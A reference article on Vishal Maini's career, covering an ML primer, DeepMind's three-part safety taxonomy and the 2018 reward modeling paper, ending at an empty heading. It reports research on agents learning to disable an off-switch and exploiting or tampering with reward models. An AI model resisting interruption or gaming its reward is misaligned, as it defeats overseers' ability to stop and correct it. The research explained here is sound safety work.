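# Vishal Maini: career and work on machine learning, AI safety and AI investment

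## Before DeepMind: Yale, Upstart and "Machine Learning for Humans" (to 2017)

Vishal Maini is a venture investor who previously worked at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Maini studied economics at Yale, led growth at the online lender Upstart and in 2017 co-wrote a free primer on machine learning, the methods by which computers find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. They worked at DeepMind from 2018, first in strategic communications and then in deployment strategy (planning how, when and under what conditions to release and use advanced AI systems), and co-authored two texts that set out the company's safety research. Maini founded the venture fund Mythos Ventures in 2023.

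### Yale and Upstart

According to one line of Maini's own biography on the Effective Altruism Forum (username vishal), Maini studied economics at Yale. That line is the only evidence for the subject, and it gives no graduation year. *Student nonprofit helps struggling entrepreneurs* (2011), in Arizona State University's student newspaper, The State Press, identified Maini and a high school friend, Paul Gu, as Yale undergraduates. In May 2011 the two had started the Arizona Microcredit Initiative with another school friend, Eric McKay, on a $4,000 university grant, to coach and lend to small entrepreneurs who could not get ordinary credit. Students were still running it eleven years later, according to ASU News' *ASU student-led organization helps entrepreneurs start, expand ventures* (2022).

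Gu went on to co-found Upstart and much later became a partner at Mythos. Maini joined Upstart too, but the dates come only from *Vishal Maini*, a republished copy of Maini's own career profile. It lists a "special ops" job in 2013–14, then growth marketing manager in 2014–16 and head of growth in 2016–17. The profile is also the only source for the claim that Maini took the company's growth work from launch to $600 million in loans and a team of six. That figure is plausible, since Upstart counted $480 million in loans in the second half of 2016 and more than $1 billion by September 2017. The author note in the August 2017 primer gives some support for the end date, describing Maini as having "most recently led growth at Upstart".

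American lenders usually judge applicants by their income and FICO score, a number computed from past borrowing. This works badly for people who have not borrowed much. Future Nexus' *A 23 Year Old Backed By Mark Cuban, Eric Schmidt* (2014) recounted that one online lender turned Gu down and another offered an interest rate in the high twenties, despite Gu's good salary, because Gu had less than three years of credit history.

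Upstart's model used more than 50 variables beyond the FICO score, according to the company's slides *A Smarter Loan. You Earned it*. These included the applicant's schools, degrees, academic performance, occupation and employer. For each past loan, Upstart had the borrower's attributes at the time of application and knew whether the borrower had kept up the payments, so a program could search the records for combinations of attributes that tended to precede default. The resulting model estimated a new applicant's risk of default, and Upstart used the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what rate. The company updated the model daily with new repayment data, while by its account other lenders updated theirs two or three times a year.

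Outsiders can't easily establish how much better this worked. When Upstart grouped borrowers by FICO score, the score accounted for about 20% of the variation in default rates between groups. The figure for Upstart's own score was 82%, but the two charts used different groups, so the figures are not directly comparable. A better test came after Maini had left. On September 14, 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, sent Upstart a letter, signed by D’Angelo (2017), stating that the Bureau's staff had no present intention to recommend action against the model under the law on discrimination in lending. The law mattered because a variable such as someone's university can stand in for race or class. In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a conventional one and report the results. *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin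 and Watkins, 2019) reported these main findings: 27% more approvals, average interest rates 16% lower on approved loans, and no disparities that called for further analysis under the agreed plan. Upstart produced those numbers, and the Bureau did not replicate them. They also reflect the combined effect of the extra data and the machine learning, so nobody can tell from them how much the machine learning alone contributed.

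Maini's job was to find borrowers through marketing, partnerships, advertising and analytics. Upstart's slides show the cost of acquiring a customer falling from $497 per loan in the summer of 2015 to $358 a year later, but not how much of the drop was due to Maini. Nothing in the profile connects Maini with building the credit model. According to the primer's author note, however, Upstart used machine learning to acquire users as well as to price loans, so the technique was used in Maini's own department.

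### The primer and its co-author

In *Machine Learning for Humans*, Maini and Sabri (2017) explain the field in five parts and an appendix. They published it on Medium on August 19, 2017, and also released it as a free 97-page e-book. They wrote most of it on trains and in cafes and pubs during a ten-day trip to the United Kingdom. One of their aims was to "solidify our own understanding" of the subject, and the book can fairly be read as the work of two quick, well-prepared learners.

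Samer Sabri was the co-author with the technical training. UC San Diego's *Incoming Grad Student Co-Authors Guide to "Machine Learning for Humans"* (2017) described Sabri as a new master's student in computer science with a 2013 Yale degree in the subject. In between, Sabri had advised large companies at the consulting firm McKinsey, co-founded Conigo Labs, a software business in Lebanon, and started TableScribe, which made a reporting tool for small firms.

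The pair wrote for technical people who wanted to catch up quickly, non-technical people willing to put up with some mathematics, and anyone curious about how machines think. In the Medium edition of *Machine Learning for Humans* (2017), they estimated the reading time at two to three hours.

Part 1 explains why machine learning matters. Part 2, in three installments, covers supervised learning, in which the computer learns from examples that include the right answer. The first example is predicting income. Someone could write a rule by hand, such as adding $5,000 a year for each year of higher education. In machine learning, the computer finds the starting income and the increase per year of education itself. It guesses both numbers, measures how far the predicted incomes fall from the real ones (the average squared gap, or "loss"), works out which small change to each number would reduce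 the loss, makes the change, and repeats until no change helps. This procedure is called gradient descent, and "Machine Learning for Humans" compares it to walking downhill blindfolded. The goal is to make accurate predictions for people the model has not seen. A curve that passes through every known point has usually learned random variation in the data, which is called overfitting.

"Machine Learning for Humans" uses lending to illustrate classification, the task of assigning a label. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of facts about a loan application and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the application is fraudulent: p = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)), where x is a fact about the application and the two betas are the numbers to learn. The lender then picks a cut-off, but the text has the lender grant loans above it and refuse them below it, which is backwards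 for a probability of fraud. Part 2 ends with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Logistic regression and random forests were both on Upstart's list.

Part 3 covers unsupervised learning, in which the data come without answers and the computer looks for groups or a more compact description. Its example is Acxiom, a marketing firm that sorts American households into 70 clusters for advertisers. Part 4 explains neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units and learn their own intermediate features. It also describes a drawback of this approach. A person chose the inputs to a linear regression and can interpret the result, but the features inside a deep network "aren’t explained anywhere in English". Part 5 covers reinforcement learning, and the appendix lists courses, textbooks and projects for further study.

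There is little evidence of the primer's reach. A copy is in a course folder at the University of Ioannina in Greece, so at least one teacher probably used it. The online course company Coursera still recommends it as the best free resource in its 2026 guide, *9 Machine Learning Books for Beginners*.

### The robot mouse

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts, to collect as much reward as it can by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. Maini and Sabri use the example of a robot mouse in a maze, where cheese is worth 1,000 points, water 10 points and an electric shock minus 100, while most moves earn nothing. These values make up the reward function, r(x, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state x. For the mouse, the state is its position and the action is a move forward, back, left or right.

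Suppose the mouse finds three sources of water near the entrance. If it only repeats actions that have led to a reward so far, it will stay there and never find the cheese. A simple remedy is to take the best action it knows 80% of the time and a random one the other 20%, and to lower the random share as it learns the maze.

Rewards may also lie many steps ahead, so the agent needs a way to weigh later against sooner. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does this: a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γ^t times its face value. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 5 after three steps is worth 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, today. The agent's goal is to make the discounted total as large as possible. In the method known as Q-learning it keeps an estimate, Q, of the total it can expect from each action in each position, and corrects the estimate after every move:

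new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q available from the next position − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. These updates spread value backwards through the maze, square by square, from the cheese toward the entrance. In 2015 DeepMind replaced the table of estimates with a neural network and reached roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. "Machine Learning for Humans" quotes this result at length.

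The choice between water and cheese can be worked out exactly. The sum that follows is this reference's own arithmetic and does not appear in the primer. Let γ be 0.9, and let the mouse drink at every step from now on. The water is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Cheese n steps away is worth 1,000 × 0.9^n. That comes to about 109 at 21 steps and about 98 at 22, so the cheese is the better goal only if it is at most 21 steps away. (This assumes that the mouse meets nothing on the way and that the run ends at the cheese.)

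A more patient mouse does not always prefer the cheese. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, endless water is worth 1,000, which is more than cheese at any distance. The mouse should therefore stay by the entrance, which "Machine Learning for Humans" describes as a trap. Whoever picks the rewards and the discount factor also determines the best behavior, perhaps without noticing.

### AI risk in the primer

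The beginning and end of the primer contain the earliest views on AI safety found under Maini's name, from before he worked at DeepMind. In Part 1, Maini and Sabri define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Such a system could reprogram itself, and each improvement could help it make the next. They write that this cycle might lead to an "intelligence explosion" over anything from many decades to a single day. They take the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom they quote as arguing in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

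They cite a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Estimates from practitioners they had spoken to ranged from a few years to "never". They conclude that superintelligence could be one of the best or worst things to happen to the species, and that the hard part is specifying such systems' goals in a way that is friendly to humans. They compare people who build a superintelligence to mice that have designed a human and can only hope it will keep fetching cheese.

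The argument is incomplete because "Machine Learning for Humans" gives no reason why each round of self-improvement should make the next one easier. Without one, the cycle could just as well gradually stop. The authors seem to have been less confident in one version than in the other, since the e-book has "If we create an AI that can improve itself" where the Medium edition has "Once we create". Only the e-book includes the question of which technical approaches to teaching AI systems to behave are the most promising. Both versions carry the same date, so it is unclear which wording came first.

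The closing pages of "Machine Learning for Humans" are more interesting because they build on the earlier lessons to discuss what reward function humans maximize. Pleasure and pain are part of it, but so are right and wrong, love and purpose, and moral philosophers have argued over the question since ancient times. In an Atari game, the reward is the score. Choosing a reward for a self-driving car is harder. "Getting safely to the destination" works until the car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit one, and the answer may change again if the one is a child. Nobody can write out all such cases, but computers learned to recognize cats from examples without anyone writing out what a cat looks like, so perhaps a machine could learn values too. Getting a machine to learn what people value when nobody can write it down exactly is called the value learning problem. "Machine Learning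 for Humans" suggests that few technical problems people ever face will matter more.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with cats, which is weaker than the authors allow. People agree on which pictures show cats, so those examples have reliable labels, but they disagree on when to swerve, and the authors remark that the answer depends on one's values. Someone would still have to decide whose judgments a machine should learn from. Maini next addressed the problem in DeepMind's much more technical reward modeling paper of November 2018, which he co-authored.

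The appendix has a short reading list on AI safety. For a quick start, it lists a blog post by Johannes Heidecke on the risks of AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain, and an essay on the AI revolution from the website Wait But Why. The longer option is *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The appendix also lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two research groups that worked on the subject, and a syllabus from the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

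## Joining DeepMind and classifying AI safety problems (2018)

Maini joined DeepMind as strategic communications manager in 2018, the year after the primer came out. According to their own career profile, *Vishal Maini*, they held that job until 2020 and then moved to deployment strategy. Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023) instead called Maini "a former DeepMind researcher".

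The profile is the better evidence for the title, because it gives a specific job with years and people rarely make their own past sound less technical than it was. Bloomberg's article, published five years later to report on Maini's new fund, gave neither a job title nor dates for the time at DeepMind. The word "researcher" has some basis, since Maini co-authored two texts on safety research in 2018 and, according to Bloomberg, focused on safe and ethical AI at DeepMind, but this does not show that Maini held a research post. The profile is slightly misleading about the two texts, because it links to them under the deployment strategy job of 2020–21, although both came out while Maini worked in communications.

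### The first post on the safety blog

DeepMind's safety researchers started a public blog in September 2018. Vika (2018) announced it on the forum LessWrong on September 27, in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, and credited the first post to Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Ortega, the specialist of the two, led DeepMind's Safety Analysis Team, had written a doctoral thesis on how agents with limited resources should make decisions, and later founded the AI startup Daios. Vika does not specify what each of them contributed to the post.

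Ortega and Maini sorted the technical problems of AI safety into three classes: specification (defining the right purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling a running system). They planned for later posts on the blog to fit broadly into this framework. They expected their views to change, but thought the three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation".

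Researchers at the time had no common list of AI safety problems. Leike, Martic and colleagues noted this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a DeepMind paper that Ortega co-authored, and cited several recent attempts to reach a consensus. In one of these, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark used four headings: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against manipulation, and control once the system is running. Basic terms were not settled either, and they called all four "robustness research".

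A shared scheme might also help researchers solve the problems. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) hoped that classifying problems consistently would lead to solutions for whole classes at once, including problems nobody had identified yet.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

The 2017 gridworlds include a concrete example of failure for each class. A gridworld is a board of at most ten by ten squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Leike and colleagues built nine to illustrate eight safety problems, and trained two reinforcement learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each.

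Ortega and Maini introduced specification with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The difficulty, in their words, is "how do we state what we want?" They distinguished three versions of a system's purpose, which Analytics India Magazine listed in *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*. The ideal specification is what the designer wishes for, the design specification is the blueprint the designer uses, and the revealed specification is the purpose implied by the finished system's behavior.

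In the boat race gridworld, the ideal specification is to complete laps of a track as fast as possible. The design specification is a reward of 3 points each time the boat enters a square marked with an arrow in the clockwise direction. Both programs learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earns as much as racing does. Their behavior matched the design specification, but the design specification didn't match the ideal one. Krakovna and Kumar class such mistakes as design problems, along with side effects, which are damage an agent does because its instructions don't mention what it should leave alone. A mismatch can also arise later, when the design specification is sound but the system's behavior departs from it.

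A robust system keeps working safely when conditions change or someone attacks it. Analytics India Magazine reported two approaches from the post, preventing failures and recovering from them by stabilizing or by losing performance gradually. In the lava gridworld, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and is then tested with the bridge moved one square. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. After training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the test and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

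Harm during learning also counts as a robustness problem. On an island where water destroys the robot, both programs learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process.

Ortega and Maini divided assurance into monitoring (inspecting a system to analyze and predict its behavior) and enforcement (controlling and restricting that behavior). Monitoring includes interpretability, which means making a system's decisions understandable to people, and enforcement includes interruptibility, the ability to stop a system safely.

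The off-switch gridworld shows how enforcement can fail. The agent's route to the goal runs through a corridor where an interruption stops it half the time. A stopped agent keeps losing a point per step and finishes the 100-step run with a score of −100. If the agent first detours to press a button, the interruption no longer works and it always reaches the goal. The A2C agent learned to press the button because uninterrupted runs earned more, even though it was not rewarded for resisting interruption itself.

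Rainbow left the button alone because it is a descendant of Q-learning, the method the robot mouse used in its maze. When the interruption overrode a move, Rainbow updated its reward estimate for the move it was forced to make, and the estimate for the move it had chosen stayed the same. The interruptions therefore never made the corridor look worse. (Leike and colleagues had to adjust their program slightly to get this result.)

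The learning method that helped with interruption made the agent less robust in another gridworld. Drinking a flask of whisky earned the agent 5 points but made it move at random most of the time, which kept it from a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated its future reward as if it would still walk straight to the gold. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa, an update rule that learns from the moves the agent actually makes, avoided the flask.

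### What assurance added

In 2017 Leike and colleagues had only two classes, specification and robustness, and an exact test for telling them apart. Each gridworld has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers actually want. If R and R* are the same, the gridworld poses a robustness problem, and if they differ, it poses a specification problem. In the boat race, R counts arrows and R* counts laps, so it is a specification problem. In the lava world the two functions are identical, so it is a robustness problem.

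Training itself pushes an agent toward robustness, because a more robust agent usually collects more reward. Nothing in training corrects a faulty reward function, since the agent collects more reward by exploiting the fault. Leike and colleagues therefore gave specification problems higher priority and suggested learning the reward function from people as a possible remedy. Maini's second text of 2018 took this approach.

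The test works only if someone can write R* down. That was possible on a ten-by-ten board, but in real applications R* is only implicit in what the designer wants. Developers who cannot calculate it need other ways to check whether a system is behaving well, and a way to stop it if it is not. The 2018 scheme classified this work as assurance. Leike and colleagues had left out interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a requirement) because these were hard to turn into gridworlds. They had also warned that tests can reveal problems but can never prove there are none.

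The extra class made the scheme more complete but less exact. Leike and colleagues had counted interruptibility as a specification problem, but a year later Ortega and Maini counted it as an assurance problem. Both labels are defensible, because an engineer can either change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by pressing the button or put the button out of its reach. The classes therefore work better for sorting remedies than failures, since one failure can have several remedies.

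### Later use

Other researchers soon adopted the scheme. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explained it with a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt. The robot might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever (specification), or break a vase because it had not encountered one in training (robustness). Its owner might be unable to understand it or switch it off (assurance). At DeepMind, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, used the gap between ideal and design specification to analyze systems that act only by writing text. They noted that Ortega and Maini had taken their examples from video games and gridworlds rather than concentrating on language.

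The scheme also reached policy readers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses the same three categories in a series of briefs on AI safety. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* separates what the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. These are the ideal, design and revealed specifications, though the brief doesn't use those names. LawAI's *The governance misspecification problem* applies the idea to legislation. A law that regulates AI models by the computing power used to train them relies on a proxy, much as the boat's reward did.

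The meaning of "assurance" has changed since 2018. CSET defines it as whether human operators can analyze and understand a system, and no longer includes control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adopted CSET's categories, treated assurance as nearly the same as interpretability, and described the three categories as insufficient for teams of people and machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines assurance much more broadly, as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected, which requires good specification among other things. Robustness has kept its 2018 meaning in all three sources.

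Google DeepMind itself now divides the subject differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas of risk:

- misuse, in which a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm;
- misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing it;
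- structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and systems, with no single one at fault.

Ortega and Maini asked which part of the engineering needs work, whereas Shah and colleagues ask who, if anyone, is the adversary, because defenses against a malicious person differ from those against a malicious machine. Shah and colleagues also claim less for their list than Ortega and Maini did for theirs, writing that it is "not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave things out.

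This framework still uses the older terms. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flawed specification, and goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a goal that fits the training data but is wrong in new situations. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had again used King Midas to illustrate the first in *Specification gaming* (2020). Goal misgeneralization doesn't fit into a single category of the 2018 scheme, because it involves both a specification that was too loose and a failure that appears only when conditions change. Assurance has become the last step in the plans against both misuse and misalignment. In this step, a separate team tries to break the safeguards, and the developer sets out a structured argument that the system is safe.

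Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still refer readers to the 2025 paper for their team's overall vision. Their team is the main one at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. At least three of the seven research areas they describe would have counted as assurance in 2018: control and monitoring of agents, interpretability, and alignment evaluations. These are one team's projects and may not represent the field, but they suggest that assurance, the class missing from the gridworlds, now takes up much of the work.

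### Where misuse fits

The clearest objection to the 2018 scheme is that it has no category for misuse. If a hacker asks a chatbot to help with an attack and it does, the system has followed its instructions and nothing has malfunctioned. Kenton and colleagues set malicious use aside as a separate issue, and Shah and colleagues made it one of their four areas.

Ortega and Maini defined specification by the designer's wishes, not the user's. If a designer does not want a chatbot to help hackers, the ideal specification includes refusing them, and a chatbot that helps them fails to meet it. If a hacker gets around a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, the failure is one of robustness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses this case to explain the term. Monitoring for such requests and blocking them counts as assurance.

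This reply covers a customer who misuses a company's product, but not a designer who wants to do harm or a thief who steals a model and removes its safeguards, because in those two cases the system does exactly what the person in charge of it wants. To guard against theft, Shah and colleagues propose measures such as limiting how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These measures protect the system from people and fit none of the three classes.

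## The reward modeling paper of November 2018 and what followed from it

Two months after the blog post, Maini and five co-authors published a research paper on specification problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. It proposes solving this through reward modeling, which means learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to optimize it.

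Maini is listed fifth, after Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt and Miljan Martic and before Shane Legg. The paper does not state who contributed what, so no single idea can be credited to Maini. Leike, Martic and Legg had already worked on the basic method, training agents from human preferences, with OpenAI researchers in 2017.

### Learning what to achieve

An Atari game comes with a score, but for tasks like answering email or running a business, the goal exists only in the user's intentions. It can also be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once turned a game in its favor with a move that no human would have recommended. Other agents have surprised their designers by exploiting a bug in a simulator.

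Leike and colleagues separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The agent acts and the user judges the results. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these judgments and scores the agent's behavior. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to get higher scores. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the user keeps judging new behavior as the agent changes.

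Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a simple form of feedback. A person watches two clips of the agent playing, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the one closer to the goal. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is:

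P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the person's actual choices. (The formula is the logistic curve from the primer's loan example, applied to the difference between the totals.)

The designer of the robot mouse had to decide how many points cheese and water were worth. With reward modeling, the user only compares results, and does not have to watch every move or know which earlier move led to success. The agent learns which moves lead to success through reinforcement learning, so it can become better at the task than the user. Developers can also inspect the reward model separately to see what the agent is being trained to pursue, or keep the reward model and use it with a more capable agent.

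### Two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues thought this reasonable because most people can learn what others want, and because machine learning already handles fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The 2018 paper considers only one agent and one user, so it avoids the disagreement between people that weakens the primer's comparison with cats. Learning one user's intentions is still difficult because, as Leike and colleagues acknowledged, users are usually not aware of all their own preferences.

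The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't judge it either. For these, they suggested also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

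The analogy is weaker for explanations than for round trips, because a false explanation may persuade its reader, while a false round trip always fails the check. Leike and colleagues raised this worry about debate, a rival proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than their judges at persuasion and deception. The same question applies to any agent that explains its own work.

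### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for results that a person cannot judge unaided because they are too technical, too long or too slow to appear. The user first trains an agent, A(1), by reward modeling with ordinary feedback. Each trained agent, A(k−1), then helps the user judge the next, more capable agent, A(k), for example by summarizing data, supplying background information or solving part of the problem.

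One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so the user first trains assistants to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarize character development and assess the flow of the prose. Each task is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The user then rates each book the writing agent produces with the help of the assistants' reports, and these ratings train the writing agent's reward model.

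The reports have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot is copied from another book, the writing agent loses no reward by copying. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looked for aspects the first had missed.

The paper leaves open whether errors accumulate. A mistake by A(k−1) might lead to a larger one in A(k), or the training might dampen it, for instance by using several assistants or by training agents to look for each other's mistakes. As a rough illustration, which is not in the paper, if each new agent's judgments were only 95% as reliable as the last agent's, reliability would fall to about 60% of its starting level after ten steps. If the errors stay within bounds, the whole chain can be argued to be safe by induction, which means showing that the first agent is safe and that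 each safe agent leads to a safe successor.

### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues expected five main difficulties in applying reward modeling to harder tasks. They suggested exploring ten approaches, most of which address more than one difficulty. The table pairs each difficulty with one approach.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | One proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | The reward model needs more judgments than people can afford to give | Use existing films and prose, which contain a lot of information about human intentions |
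| Feedback distribution | The reward model is unreliable in situations unlike those it learned from | Estimate the model's uncertainty, so that the agent can defer to a person when it is high |
| Reward hacking | The agent gains more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in how reward is determined | Keep giving feedback while the agent trains, so that the user can correct loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient | Train a separate model to block dangerous actions |
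| Reward-result gap | The agent behaves as if it had a different goal from the one in the reward model, perhaps because it explored too little | Search for inputs that make the system fail, and train it on them |

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million, based on 500,000 hours of film, ten hours of work per hour of film and pay of $10 an hour. It favored blocking a dangerous action over punishing it with a large negative reward, because the agent might accept the punishment to collect a larger reward later.

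Reward hacking takes two forms. In reward gaming, the agent finds behavior that the reward function scores higher than it should. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World, for example, lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. Better software security may prevent tampering, but preventing gaming requires a better reward model. Leike and colleagues called the question of whether reward gaming can be overcome in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

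### The frozen reward model

The paper's main evidence on reward gaming came from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned nine games without access to the score. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded play, then trained against a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons in place of a person. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agents became better than humans at Pong and Enduro.

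Ibarz and colleagues then froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents from scratch against them. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside their reward models, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they learned to exploit loopholes in the frozen models, and their predicted scores rose while their real scores collapsed.

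Hero is the most worrying of the three because Leike and colleagues listed it among the games in which the learned reward matched the true one well, yet a new agent still found a way to exploit the reward model. A reward model that passes a test on one agent's play can therefore still fail when another agent starts searching for high scores.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. With continuing feedback, the agent's real score sometimes dropped while its predicted score rose, but the next comparisons corrected the fault. This is good evidence for continuing feedback in Atari games, where a judge can usually see what went wrong, but weaker evidence for complex tasks, where the judge might miss the loophole.

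Human judges also introduced errors. They did clearly worse than the scoring program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To encourage promising behavior, they sometimes rewarded clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless moves.

### What the paper left out

Leike and colleagues wrote that further research would have to establish whether reward modeling scales, and they did not promise that carrying out their program would achieve alignment. They thought it impossible to trust an AI system completely and aimed for new systems that were demonstrably more aligned than existing ones. As evidence for outsiders, they suggested "safety certificates", such as a score on a secret test held by a third party or a proof that a computer can check.

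"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also left out whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and when an agent should disobey. According to the paper, its method would work with any ethical or legal framework, given enough feedback. These omissions mean that the paper only partly answered the primer's value learning problem, which concerned people in general. They also left room for misuse. The paper defined a system's purpose by the user's intentions, while the blog post had defined it by the designer's wishes, so an agent that perfectly followed a criminal's intentions would be aligned in the paper's sense.

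### The five co-authors today

Most of Maini's co-authors still work on AI research or safety:

- **Jan Leike** went on to co-lead the Superalignment team at OpenAI and then the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*, a profile from a training program for safety researchers.
- **David Krueger**, an intern at DeepMind when the paper was written, is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of the Mila research institute, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. Krueger also founded Evitable, which Democracy Now!'s *David Krueger* describes as a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risk. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, reported Krueger's warning that slowing AI development would not be enough to prevent disaster.
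- **Tom Everitt** is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.
- **Miljan Martic** is a senior research engineer and team lead at DeepMind, according to me.sh's *Miljan Martic*, an undated profile that may be out of date.
- **Shane Legg** is co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind and leads its AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

### From games to language models

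Reward models became widely known through the training of language models. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) traces this to a series of papers published between 2019 and 2022. In the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score well. This is the loop from the 2018 paper with text in place of Atari clips, although both go back to the preference work of 2017. Leike, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4.

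Early reward models gave each answer a single score. Researchers have since developed process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. This gives more detailed feedback, but having people label every step is rarely practical at scale. Researchers have also developed generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing the better answer. In the standard version that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes, training checks only the choice, not the critique, so a model may learn to choose correctly for bad reasons.

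Dividing an evaluation into parts, as in the fantasy novel example, does not always help either. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that having a model write a list of criteria for each new task can make its judgments worse, because the criteria are too rigid or don't suit the model applying them. Reusable instructions for a whole subject area worked better, though the experiments did not test them in reinforcement learning.

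Some training now relies less on human judgment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes rewards that come from stored reference answers, the model's own statistics or observable results in an environment. With these rewards, a person doesn't have to judge each answer, but they don't help when nobody can specify what a good result would look like. Leike and colleagues designed reward modeling for that case.

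The recursive part of the program continues as one branch of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Google DeepMind's main safety team works on a related idea called "amplified oversight", according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. At OpenAI, Leike later aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a human, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discussed this plan, which had a four-year deadline. The plan resembles another example from the 2018 paper, an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers while other agents help people review them.

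### Is judging still easier than producing?

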